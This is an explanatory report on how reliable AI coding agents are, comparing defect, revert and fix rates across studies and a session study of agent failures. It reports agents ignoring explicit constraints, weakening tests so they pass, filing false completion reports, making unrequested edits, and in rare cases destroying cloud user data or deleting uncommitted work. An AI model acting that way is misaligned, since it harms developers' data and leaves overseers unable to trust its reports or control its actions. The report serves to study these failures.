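# How reliable AI coding assistants are: recurring defects, error rates and the human review they need

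## How coding assistants work and what counts as a defect

An AI coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to write or change code at a developer's request. A language model is a program that has been trained on a very large body of text, including source code, and continues whatever text it receives. If it receives the first line of a function, it produces a likely remainder. It can also produce a likely repair for a slow web page from a complaint about the page and the files behind it. This process does not guarantee that the code is right. How far anyone can rely on the code depends on the model and on what the tool and the developer do with the code afterwards.

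Assistants take three forms, and many products offer all of them. Completion tools propose the next few words or lines while the developer types. In a chat, the developer describes a problem, gets back a block of code and copies it into the project. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and tests, and works through many steps by itself. The difference that matters most for reliability is how much of the work a person sees. Someone who accepts a completion has at least glanced at it, but someone who hands a task to an agent may not see any code until several hundred lines are finished.

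The main coding agents in late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot (which began in 2021 as a completion tool), Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers the work of all of these except Jules, collected up to 20 November 2025 from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. The same product can run different models, because companies replace their models every few months and some products let the developer choose among several. A figure for Copilot from 2025 may well describe a model that hardly anyone still uses.

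### How much code AI writes

The highest figures come from companies that build the models. In the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026 for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a whole set of changes, and does not give the amount of generated code that reaches customers without human editing. For May 2026, the company had instead reported Claude's share of the code merged into production (accepted into the project's code). That share was over 80%, up from single digits when Claude Code came out in February 2025, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026).

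AI generated 25% of Google's new code in 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft figure of 20% to 30% for 2025.

Outside these companies, the numbers come mostly from surveys. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked professionals what share of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and the 979 answers averaged 42%. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, asked 200 American managers a similar question about their organizations' weekly output, and 67% chose the range from 51% to 75%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging such figures. The warning is sound because the figures are different people's estimates of different things, and both surveys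 drew on people or companies already using AI.

The number is much lower in open-source projects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review before a project accepts them. In 489 popular Python projects, agents had opened 9,428 of 220,612 closed pull requests, or about 4%. The researchers identified agents' work by traces such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author. Code that a developer accepted from a completion tool or pasted from a chat leaves no such trace and is counted as human. The 4% is therefore a minimum, and some of the "human" code in such comparisons probably came from AI.

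For reviewers, the volume of code may matter more than the share written by AI. Anthropic's average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Nobody reads code 45 times as fast as in 2024, so either programs now do most of the checking at Anthropic, or much of the code is checked less than it used to be.

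### One request, from instruction to pull request

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up an export page that times out for big customers, without changing the database schema (the layout of the database's tables). The model can only take in and produce text, so the software around it assembles that text, carries out the commands the model writes, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. This loop repeats, sometimes dozens of times, until the model produces a final answer instead of another command.

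The first text contains the developer's request, the tool's own standing instructions and usually a rule file, which holds standing instructions for the project and has a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Problems can start here, because the request leaves open how fast is fast enough and how large a customer counts as big. Its one prohibition, on changing the schema, is also unclear, because the usual fix for a slow database query is to add an index, and database engineers could disagree about whether an index is part of the schema.

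Next the agent searches the project and opens some of its files. It cannot consider all of a large project at once, because every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at a time. The agent can only guess at what is in the files it does not open. If the project already has a well-tested function for sending data in small batches, an agent that misses it will write a second and perhaps worse one. If another page depends on the order of the exported rows, the agent may change that order and cause a regression, a change that worsens something that worked before.

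The model then drafts a plan. Slow code and memory problems often begin at this stage, since both tend to result from the choice of method more than from any single line. A plan to load the whole export at once and then write it out will work for a small customer but may run the server out of memory for a customer with ten million rows. Security flaws more often enter during the editing that follows, when the model leaves out something small, such as a check on who may download the finished file.

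After editing, the agent runs the program's tests and feeds their output back to the model, which corrects the code and tries again. This is the main advantage of agents over chat, because error messages give the model evidence of what the code does. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to test. If the test export has twenty rows, for example, both the fast version and the slow version pass. The agent can also make a test pass by weakening it. Its commands can affect more than the code, too. An agent with access to a live database can alter the schema in a second, regardless of what the request said.

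By now the session, the continuous exchange between the developer and the assistant, may be too long for the context window. The software around the model then shortens the older parts, often by replacing them with a summary. If the summary omits the sentence about the schema, the model continues without that sentence.

When the agent finishes, it writes a report and opens a pull request. The report is generated text, like the agent's other output, and the agent may write that all tests pass when it ran only half of them, so a careful reviewer checks the test log. A maintainer, who decides which changes a project accepts, then merges or rejects the change. Few new defects enter at this point, but it is the last good chance to catch existing ones, which is harder when the change is long and its description sounds confident.

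### Where a failure comes from

A failure in this example can come from the model, the software around it, or the request. If the model had the relevant files and a clear instruction but still wrote an unsafe query, the failure came from the model. If the software cut off the test output before the error message, or dropped an instruction from its summary, a better model might have failed in the same way. If the developer never decided whether an index was allowed, no tool could have reliably made the right choice.

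A team can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time, running the same request with another model in the same tool, then with the same model in another tool, then with clearer wording. Each variant needs several runs because a model can produce different code from the same text. Telling them apart matters because the remedies differ. For example, switching to a more expensive model won't fix a problem caused by a vague rule file.

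Published comparisons often mix the sources together. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that maintainers merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 38% of Devin's. The gap could come from the models, the software around them, the kind of work people gave to each, or developers discarding bad attempts before opening a pull request. Rua and colleagues isolate the model much better. They gave 13 models the same programming problems with the same wording, without an agent's loop of testing and repair, so differences in the results come from the models. However, this setup no longer matches how most developers work with an agent.

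### Four kinds of failure, and two kinds of memory

A defect is a fault in code that makes it wrong, slow, unsafe or hard to maintain. The most familiar defect is code that simply gives the wrong result. Apart from that, developers' complaints about assistants return to four kinds of failure:

- Ignored instructions: the developer forbids changes to the schema, and the agent adds a column to a table anyway.
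- Slow code: to list 10,000 customers with their orders, the program sends the database 10,000 separate queries where one would do.
- Mishandled memory: the server keeps a copy of every finished export and never releases it, until the machine has no memory left and the server crashes.
- Security flaws: the download page checks that a user has logged in, but omits to check that the file belongs to that user.

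A constraint violation occurs when the assistant breaks an explicit instruction from the developer. It need not leave a defect in the code, which may work perfectly well, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the request can't detect it. Slowness and memory use are matters of degree, and the same function can be fine for a school project but useless for a bank. A vulnerability is a security flaw that an attacker can exploit. Code that contains one can pass every test, because most tests imitate ordinary users, who don't try to request other people's files.

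People who write about coding assistants use the word "memory" in two unrelated senses. Rua and colleagues measure "peak memory", the most working storage a program occupies while it runs. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues list "memory" among an agent's abilities, alongside planning and tool use, and mean what the assistant retains from earlier steps. A developer who complains that an assistant "has memory problems" could therefore mean that the programs it writes crash or that it lost track of an instruction from an hour ago, and these problems have different causes and need different checks. From here on, "memory" always means the memory a program uses. What an assistant retains or loses during a session falls under ignored instructions.

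### Why there is no single error rate

In a hypothetical case, an agent opens 100 pull requests over 40 sessions, containing 20,000 lines of new code. A static analysis tool, which inspects code for faults without running it, flags 60 possible defects in 30 of the pull requests. A developer reviews all 60 and confirms 20, in 12 pull requests. Two of the pull requests later break something for customers, and the team reverts them. The error rate is then 30% of pull requests if it counts those flagged, 12% if it counts those with confirmed defects, and 2% if it counts those reverted. The confirmed defects can also be reported as half a defect per session or one per thousand lines. All of these figures are correct, so a vendor and a critic could cite different error rates for the same work.

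Every unit for reporting defect rates has its own bias. A rate per pull request rises with the size of the pull requests, even if the code is no worse, and a rate per line falls when a model writes needlessly wordy code. A rate per session depends on how long sessions last. Research on whether assistants follow instructions uses this unit, in one case with 20,574 sessions. A rate per task depends on which tasks are chosen. Of the 13 models that Rua and colleagues tested, 12 solved more than 90% of 99 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Those problems are self-contained and have checkable answers, unlike a vague complaint about an export page. A program that solves a task may still be slow, so Rua and colleagues measure speed and memory separately, on the programs that passed.

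The figure depends just as much on who or what identifies the defects. A tool or a reviewer produces review findings, which are possible defects. In the invented case, two thirds of these findings were false alarms. Having a person check the findings removes most of the false alarms but does not add defects that the tool missed.

A defect rate also depends on whether bugs are counted before or after review. To compare how often agents and people introduce bugs, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues took 2,275 merged pull requests from each, so reviewers had already removed the bugs they caught. That sample is suitable for studying which bugs end up in the software, but a team deciding how closely to review an agent's code needs the rate before review, which merged changes cannot provide.

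Faults in production, the software that customers use, are the most real and the slowest to appear. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now prefers this kind of measure. In *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026), he argues that AI's share of the code is no longer relevant at Google, which tracks productivity and quality instead. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) describes him as judging AI-written code by its rollbacks, the cases in which engineers withdraw a change after accepting it. Rollbacks fell by about a third within four weeks of Google giving its developers a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the same interview by 龙. This is encouraging, and rollbacks are closer to what users care about than any share of lines. But engineers also withdraw changes that contain no defect, a slow memory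 leak can take more than four weeks to bring down a server, and a vulnerability may cause no rollback until somebody finds it.

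## How often AI-written changes contain defects

Automatic checks flag a new problem in about one of every eleven commits (saved sets of changes) by AI assistants. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, found this rate by running static analysis on the code just before and just after each of 302,579 commits by five assistants in public GitHub projects. They counted only problems on lines the commit had changed.

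Most of these problems are minor. Of the 484,366 that Liu and colleagues found, 89.3% were code smells, such as an unused variable or an error handler that catches every error without reporting it. Code smells make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6.0% were correctness errors, usually a reference to a variable that does not exist, and these appeared in one commit in 183. The remaining 4.7% were insecure patterns, which appeared in one commit in 59. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 problems by hand and judged 86% of them real.

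Static analysis misses many of the errors that customers notice first, such as a discount wrongly applied after tax. The rate of one in eleven therefore covers only faults that the tool can detect, most of them small, and the share of commits with any defect could be quite different.

Liu and colleagues found that 77% of the flagged problems were gone from the latest versions of the projects. Some had been fixed, but the figure also includes problems that disappeared when somebody deleted or rewrote the code for other reasons. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about three security problems for every two they removed. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) found a similar mix in 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents were supposed to fix bugs, with mostly code smells and fewer but often severe new bugs. Liu and colleagues didn't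 analyze human commits, so their data don't show whether people would have done better.

### Five agents, followed for 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares agents with people in the most detail. Its data come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on which much of this research relies. The sample contains 33,596 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and 4,027 by humans, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity). The human pull requests come from 810 projects in which agents also worked, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those projects. The rest come from about 2,000 projects with no human pull requests in the sample, so the two groups are only partly matched.

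Kraishan followed 26,283 pull requests for 90 days after they were merged. Developers reverted 11.5% of those written by people, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to establish a difference. Revert rates differed more among agents than between agents and people.

The five agents' combined revert rate mostly reflects Codex, which supplied three quarters of their merged pull requests. That rate is about 7.7%, a third below the human rate. The other four agents together have a rate of 13.0%, which is above the human rate.

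The revert count is rough. For each pull request, Kraishan searched later commits to the most-changed file for messages announcing a revert. This misses bad code that developers rewrote without mentioning a revert. It may also overcount, because a revert in a busy file can undo somebody else's change, and Kraishan doesn't describe checking that each revert undid the pull request in question.

Agents' code showed slightly fewer signs of security weaknesses than people's. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript for text patterns that often accompany such weaknesses, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Two of eight classes of vulnerability were clearly rarer in the agents' work, and none was clearly more common. The two were passwords or keys written directly into the code (0.9% against 2.2%)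 and commands that execute a piece of text as a program (0.2% against 0.8%). But a search for text patterns can't establish that an attacker could exploit a match. It also can't find flaws caused by absent code, such as the missing ownership check on the export page's download.

Claude Code was the exception, with a match in 9.5% of its pull requests, about twice the human rate. Its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for humans, so they had more places for a match. Per line, the difference from humans was negligible. The 9.5% is also based on only 23 matching pull requests out of 241.

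The agents differed in style too. Codex left fewer "to do" notes and overlong lines than people did. Claude Code nested its code one level deeper than the others. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code usually wrote comments, whereas the median change by Codex, Devin or a human contained none. Of 60 pairwise comparisons between groups on such measures, 44 were statistically significant, although in samples this large even a trivial difference can be significant.

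No agent's files needed notably more commits in the 90 days after a change than files that people had changed, and Copilot's needed fewer. Claude Code barely differed from people in the number of later commits. When Kraishan divided that number by the size of the original change, Claude Code had by far the lowest rate, with a median of 0.5 per 100 changed lines against 5.3 for people, but most of that gap comes from dividing by size.

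The review records are weak evidence about quality because they cover only agents' pull requests, and only 5.4% of Codex's. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, 3.6 on average. Claude Code's waited longest for their first human review, a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. The size of Claude Code's changes could explain the wait.

Kraishan concludes that the maintenance burden many people feared had not appeared within 90 days. This may be because agents write cautious, conventional code, or because people gave them small, well-specified tasks. The data can't separate the two explanations.

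### Fixes instead of reverts

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, also used AIDev and reached a less favorable result. They found that 22.9% of the agents' merged pull requests had a later pull request, merged within 30 days, that was labeled as a fix and touched the same file. Since two changes to the same file may be unrelated, they had a language model read each pair and judge whether the second repaired something the first had introduced. A person checked samples of the model's positive verdicts and found 90% correct. Only 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests had a fix that passed this test, so the model rejected every candidate fix for about four in five of the pull requests that had one. This is a reason for caution about Kraishan's reverts, which were not tested this way.

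Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with human ones from the same period. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' merged pull requests and 2.34% of the humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The results mainly reflect Codex and Devin, because the comparison period ended in June 2025 and included only four usable pull requests by Cursor and no verified fix for Copilot.

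More fixes do not necessarily mean worse code, because people may fix small faults they would otherwise have tolerated when they can ask an agent to do it in one more sentence. The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work.

The two studies even rank the agents differently:

| Agent | Median changed lines | Reverted within 90 days (Kraishan) | Verified fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
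|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. Perhaps its users fixed faulty changes that other teams would have reverted, or perhaps the difference comes from the projects, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues included only those with at least 500 stars. Claude Code's 3.2% is two pull requests out of 63, which is too small a sample to guide a choice of tool.

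Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a third measure on their matched samples of merged Python pull requests. They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" or "broken" in commit messages, then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests had introduced bugs slightly less often than people's, but the difference was negligible and mostly not statistically significant. This may be partly because developers used agents mainly for documentation, tests, and updates to the outside packages a project depends on, and correcting a typo in documentation can't make a program crash.

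### CodeRabbit's comparison

A much less favorable comparison comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI tool for code review. In CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), 320 open-source pull requests with signs of AI co-authorship had 10.83 issues each on average, and 150 without such signs had 6.45. The ratio is about 1.7, but it varies a lot by type:

| Type of issue | AI pull requests compared with human ones |
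|---|---|
| Excessive reading and writing of data | about 8 times (few cases) |
| Readability | more than 3 times |
| Security | up to 2.74 times |
| Formatting | 2.66 times |
| Simultaneous operations and order of dependencies | about 2 times |
| Error handling | nearly 2 times |
| Naming | nearly 2 times |
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 times |
| All issues rated critical or major | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

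Readability and formatting problems are high on the list, but an automatic formatter can remove many of the formatting problems before anyone reviews the code. Logic errors matter more. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, which CodeRabbit wrote and sponsored, reports 194 logic errors per 100 AI pull requests. The ratio of 1.75 implies about 111 per 100 human pull requests. People did worse on two points, typos and code that is hard to test.

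CodeRabbit benefits if AI code looks bad, because it sells a review tool, and the report ends with an invitation to try it. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but CodeRabbit also chose the sample, the categories and the way of counting, and it has described the results inconsistently. According to the report, AI pull requests have nearly twice as many gaps in error handling, but according to the Stack Overflow article, they are almost twice as likely to check for errors. The article is presumably mistaken, because the report lists error handling among AI's weaknesses.

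The article calls the issues "bugs", but they are review findings, not confirmed defects. The ratio of 1.7 still holds if the same share of findings is false in both groups, but it is too high if reviewers or tools raise more false alarms about models' coding style.

CodeRabbit says it could not confirm who wrote the code. It counted every pull request without signs of AI as human, and some of those probably contained AI code. If AI code does have more issues, this mislabeling probably made the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. A more serious concern is that pull requests with very many issues were much more common in the AI group. A few of them can considerably raise the average for 320 pull requests, so the typical AI pull request may be closer to the typical human one than the averages of 10.83 and 6.45 issues are to each other.

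### When AI changes are larger

CodeRabbit's ratio is also a count per pull request, and it depends on how large the pull requests are. Suppose the human ones in its sample changed 200 lines on average. With 6.45 findings each, that is 32.3 findings per 1,000 lines. The rate for AI then depends on the size of the AI pull requests:

| Average AI pull request | AI findings per 1,000 lines | Ratio to the human rate |
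|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 54.2 | 1.68 |
| 300 lines | 36.1 | 1.12 |
| 336 lines | 32.2 | 1.00 |
| 540 lines | 20.1 | 0.62 |

Every row uses the same 10.83 findings per pull request. Changing only the assumed size moves the result for AI code from 68% worse than human code to 38% better.

Real data support several of these rows. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no significant difference in size between agents' and people's merged pull requests, as in the first row. In Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), the average pull request grew by 51% as teams went from low to high AI use, which is close to the second row. The last row matches the ratio at Google, where AI-generated changes had a median of 89 changed lines, 2.7 times the median of 33 for human changes (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, 2026).

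The best denominator depends on what the count will be used for. A maintainer who must set aside time for each pull request needs the count per pull request. A count per line is better for judging the code itself, unless the assistant writes more code than necessary. If it uses 540 lines for a job that a person would do in 200, the extra lines lower the count per line, but the project still receives all 10.83 findings. A count per completed task would avoid the problems with both measures, but it requires people and assistants to do the same tasks, which rarely happens outside experiments.

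### Defects and incidents inside companies

Google can distinguish AI-written code from human-written code more reliably than researchers who study public projects, because its tools record whether each piece of text comes from an AI feature or the keyboard as a developer works. Tran and colleagues, who work at Google, used such records for 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026 at a large company they do not name, evidently Google. Their quality comparison covers code in C++, a language often used for programs that must run fast.

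AI-generated changes failed to build into a working program about 1.3 times as often as human ones, but engineers reverted them slightly less often (about 0.9 times the human rate). Static analysis found somewhat fewer correctness and safety problems per 1,000 lines of AI code (0.94 times the human rate) and somewhat more maintainability problems (1.08 times). Tran and colleagues infer that automatic checks and reviewers catch the worst errors before the code ships. This is plausible, and would mean that the low revert rate is partly due to the reviewers, who left 1.39 times as many comments on AI changes. A company with weaker tests and hurried reviewers could see more reverts from the same code.

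In *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (2026), presented at the information systems conference PACIS, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied a large Chinese carmaker that adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. Adoption brought no statistically significant reduction in defect density (the number of defects relative to the amount of code), and the defects that did occur were more severe. The researchers compared the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a companywide testing drive.

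The share of defects that are severe can rise without any increase in the number of severe defects. If a team used to make ten defects, two of them severe, and the assistant prevents four of the minor ones, the severe share rises from 20% to 33%, although there are still only two severe defects. Zhang and colleagues found a pattern compatible with this for code completion, which was associated with fewer defects but higher severity. This explanation fits chat less well, because chat use was associated with both more defects and higher severity. However, developers may turn to chat for harder or less familiar problems, which could by itself produce more defects.

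The largest set of figures on production incidents, such as outages, comes from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. It used records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the analysis completed in March 2026, bugs per developer rose by 54%. Faros also reports increases of 28.7% in bugs per pull request, 242.7% in incidents per pull request and 57.9% in incidents per month.

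The last two figures are very unlikely to come from the same set of teams. If each pull request led to 3.4 times as many incidents while the monthly total rose to only 1.6 times its earlier level, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that developers merged 16% more pull requests. Faros publishes a measure if at least six companies supply data for it, so each percentage may be based on a different group of companies.

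Faros' newer *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) reports that incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%, and incidents per month by 125.4%. Faros interprets this to mean that individual changes are safer but there are many more of them. That could be right, but a measure that falls from 243% to 15% in about half a year is too unstable to plan around. Comparing early quarters with late ones also attributes to AI everything else that changed in between, including any improvement in how teams record incidents.

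Managers give mixed reports on the quality of AI code. In New Relic's survey, which Faros discusses, 94% rated it better than human code at the point of review, but 78% reported that production incidents had increased.

### Duplicated code

Duplicated code can work correctly, but when it has a bug, developers must fix every copy and can easily miss one. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes an analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 by GitClear and GitKraken, which sell tools for developers. Repeated blocks of five or more lines were 81% more common than before AI assistants spread. Developers moved existing code 70% less often, a sign that they were reorganizing less of it for reuse. Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause increased by 47%.

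These are differences between years, and only a quarter of commits were AI-assisted, so the analysis cannot show how much of the change AI caused. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a more direct study by He and colleagues followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor and found lasting increases of 30% in static analysis warnings and 41% in code complexity. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which agents' code was more redundant than people's. Duplication therefore seems to be a real weakness of AI code, though its size is uncertain. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that duplication had recently grown more slowly.

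### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because some studies count problems before review and others after. CodeRabbit counted findings in pull requests, while Kraishan and Mazloomzadeh et al. examined problems that appeared after merging. Both results can hold, as Google's figures show: AI-written changes had more failed builds before acceptance but fewer reverts afterwards.

Several of these figures also describe models that companies have since replaced. The comparisons by Kraishan and by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cover agents up to July 2025, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, and CodeRabbit published in December 2025. Liu and colleagues' data run to March 2026 and Google's to April, but both mix old models with newer ones, and Tran and colleagues could not tell which model had written which code. The fall in rollbacks that Google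 saw after it introduced Gemini 4 Argon is the only figure here tied to a current model, and it covers four weeks at one company.

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but these studies are poor evidence of it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents introduced fewer bugs in the second half of the time each project used them. The models may have improved, or developers may have learned which tasks to give the agents. People have also had less time to find bugs in the more recent changes.

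Differences in tasks can bias comparisons between agents. An agent used mostly to update documentation will appear more reliable than one used to build large new features, even if both run the same model. None of the studies of public projects assigned tasks at random, so the differences between Codex, Devin and Claude Code partly reflect what their users asked for.

In January 2026, according to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much lasting code as non-users, and nine times as much code that was soon changed or deleted. GitClear attributes the productivity gap to differences in who uses AI most. If the most productive developers adopted it first, the gap reflects differences between developers more than the effect of the tool.

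Studies of public projects count AI code as human-written if it leaves no trace of AI use, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Traces are reliable where they exist. Liu and colleagues checked 99 commits by hand, and the attribution was right every time. But labeled code may not be typical of AI code, because developers who rewrite half of an agent's draft and commit it under their own name often leave no trace. Letting the agent open the pull request does leave one, so studies of labeled code probably describe AI code written with the least supervision.

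## Checking that the assistant followed its instructions

Testing code that does the wrong job is of little use, so a review should start by checking whether the assistant did what the developer asked. The reviewer can't tell this from the code alone, and also needs the request, any rule file, and preferably the session log.

### Seven forms of failure in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, drawn from 1,639 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). In 12,231 sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the other 8,343, the developer used a command-line agent (one that runs in a text terminal), usually Claude Code.

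The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, or corrected it. A language model, GPT-5.4, read all the sessions and proposed 29,896 such episodes. In a second pass, it removed those that the conversation did not support, for instance because the developer had never complained, which left 16,118. Two people checked a random sample of 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Two people also read 30 whole sessions and found that the model had caught most of the episodes in them.

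This comes to almost eight episodes per ten sessions, but the rate depends heavily on what counts as an objection. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of command-line sessions, which found that developers pushed back in 41% of turns. Using a stricter method, they themselves found about five episodes per 100 developer messages in such sessions.

They sorted the episodes into seven forms. Some episodes have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

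| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | The developer wanted a minimal change that let one database column stay empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | The developer asked for pagination and got a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, with no way to go to the next page |
| False report | 22.58% | The agent reported ten of ten tasks complete, and the feature then failed because a database column was missing |
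| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The agent wrote a test that expected the year 1961 where the program returns 1936 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blamed outdated settings for a failed build, although the errors were in the project's current files |
| Unrequested extra work | 10.20% | The developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
| Failed command | 2.87% | The agent wrote a command for the wrong type of terminal, which rejected it |

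Agents violate constraints on how they work as often as constraints on the code they write. Some agents marked tasks as done when the developer had reserved that decision, and others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. In about 5% of the violations, the model followed its habits instead of a clear instruction. One agent would not use a model the developer had named, apparently because the agent's knowledge was out of date.

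Developers are partly responsible when an agent misreads their intent. In 44.10% of these episodes, the request left out something important, and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess. A reviewer who finds the wrong feature should therefore reread the request first, because making it more precise may be the only fix needed.

False reports matter most for review. In more than a quarter of them, the agent said it had met a constraint that it had violated. Reviewers therefore can't rely on an agent's statement that, for example, it left the schema alone.

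Unrequested work often began when a developer asked a question and the agent treated it as permission to edit. Developers took over from the agent more often after unrequested work than after any other form of problem, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to remove.

### Causes and damage

The most common cause, at 36.49%, was a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received. Tang and colleagues used this label when no more specific cause fitted, so it largely restates the problem. They could not determine the cause in another 26.85% of episodes. Vague instructions accounted for 15.36%, acting before gathering enough information for 11.11%, going beyond the task for 9.47%, lost context for 4.30%, and the model's defaults for 2.44%. These figures are rough, because the two human experts chose the same causes in only 65% of the episodes they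 both labeled.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused easily reversed damage, such as a broken build, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. The boundary between wasted effort and minor damage is unclear, and the model's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself. The method makes a low rate of self-correction likely even if agents often catch their own mistakes, because an error that the agent repairs before the developer notices it draws no objection and so does not appear in the data. The low damage figures also depend on the developers having watched the agent and stepped in.

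One of the 11 serious cases involved Terraform, a tool that creates and changes cloud services from text files. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent edited the Terraform settings for the user pool, the service that stores user accounts. The edits replaced the pool, and the developer wrote that this had destroyed existing user data. After the developer objected, the agent made another change that would have deleted the pool again, but an error revealed this in time. The developer reverted the code, recovered what they could by hand, and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

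Tang and colleagues classify this case as a constraint violation, but the quoted conversation contains no earlier instruction to preserve the pool. They argue that the agent should have inferred one once the data loss was visible. The first deletion was dangerous, but nobody had explicitly forbidden it, whereas the second attempt came despite a furious objection. Other serious cases were clearer violations. One agent finalized a release without the required confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

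### Editors, command lines and the trend

Command-line sessions had fewer episodes per developer message than editor sessions (0.051 against 0.132), but constraint violations made up a larger share of them (49.49% against 32.26%). That is roughly 2.5 constraint violations per 100 messages at the command line and 4.3 in editors. One message to a command-line agent often sets off much more work, so the lower rate doesn't show that these agents follow instructions better.

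Faulty code was a more common complaint in editors (22.89% of episodes) than on the command line (8.49%). When command-line agents did damage, it reached beyond the code at hand in about 41% of cases, for example to the wrong branch of the project or to a live website, compared with about 16% in editors. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that moving the same agent from the command line to an editor would make it safer.

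Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 messages fell by about 0.8 each month. Constraint violations and false reports grew as a share of these episodes, but because the total fell, that does not necessarily mean there were more of them. The same is true of the share of severe defects at the Chinese carmaker.

The share of constraint violations grew both in editors and at the command line, so the increase is probably real. The evidence for an increase in false reports is weaker, because it is not statistically significant within either group. Part of the increase may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, in which false reports are more common. Tang and colleagues suggest that companies train models to write code that passes tests, which is easy to measure, and have had less success measuring obedience and honest reporting. That would explain why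 faulty code shrank as a share while constraint violations and false reports grew.

The study's main weakness is that it misses failures developers don't comment on. It records no episode when a developer silently deletes an unwanted file, gives up on the session or believes a false report, so the true number of failures is higher than the count. The shares are probably skewed as well. People tend to complain when an agent ignores an order but may quietly fix a small bug, which would make constraint violations look like a larger share of failures than they are.

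The logs also come from volunteers who published their sessions, and none cover private company projects. Most of the logs don't record which model was used, and all of them predate the models that developers use in late 2026. The study is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often current agents fail.

### How instructions get lost

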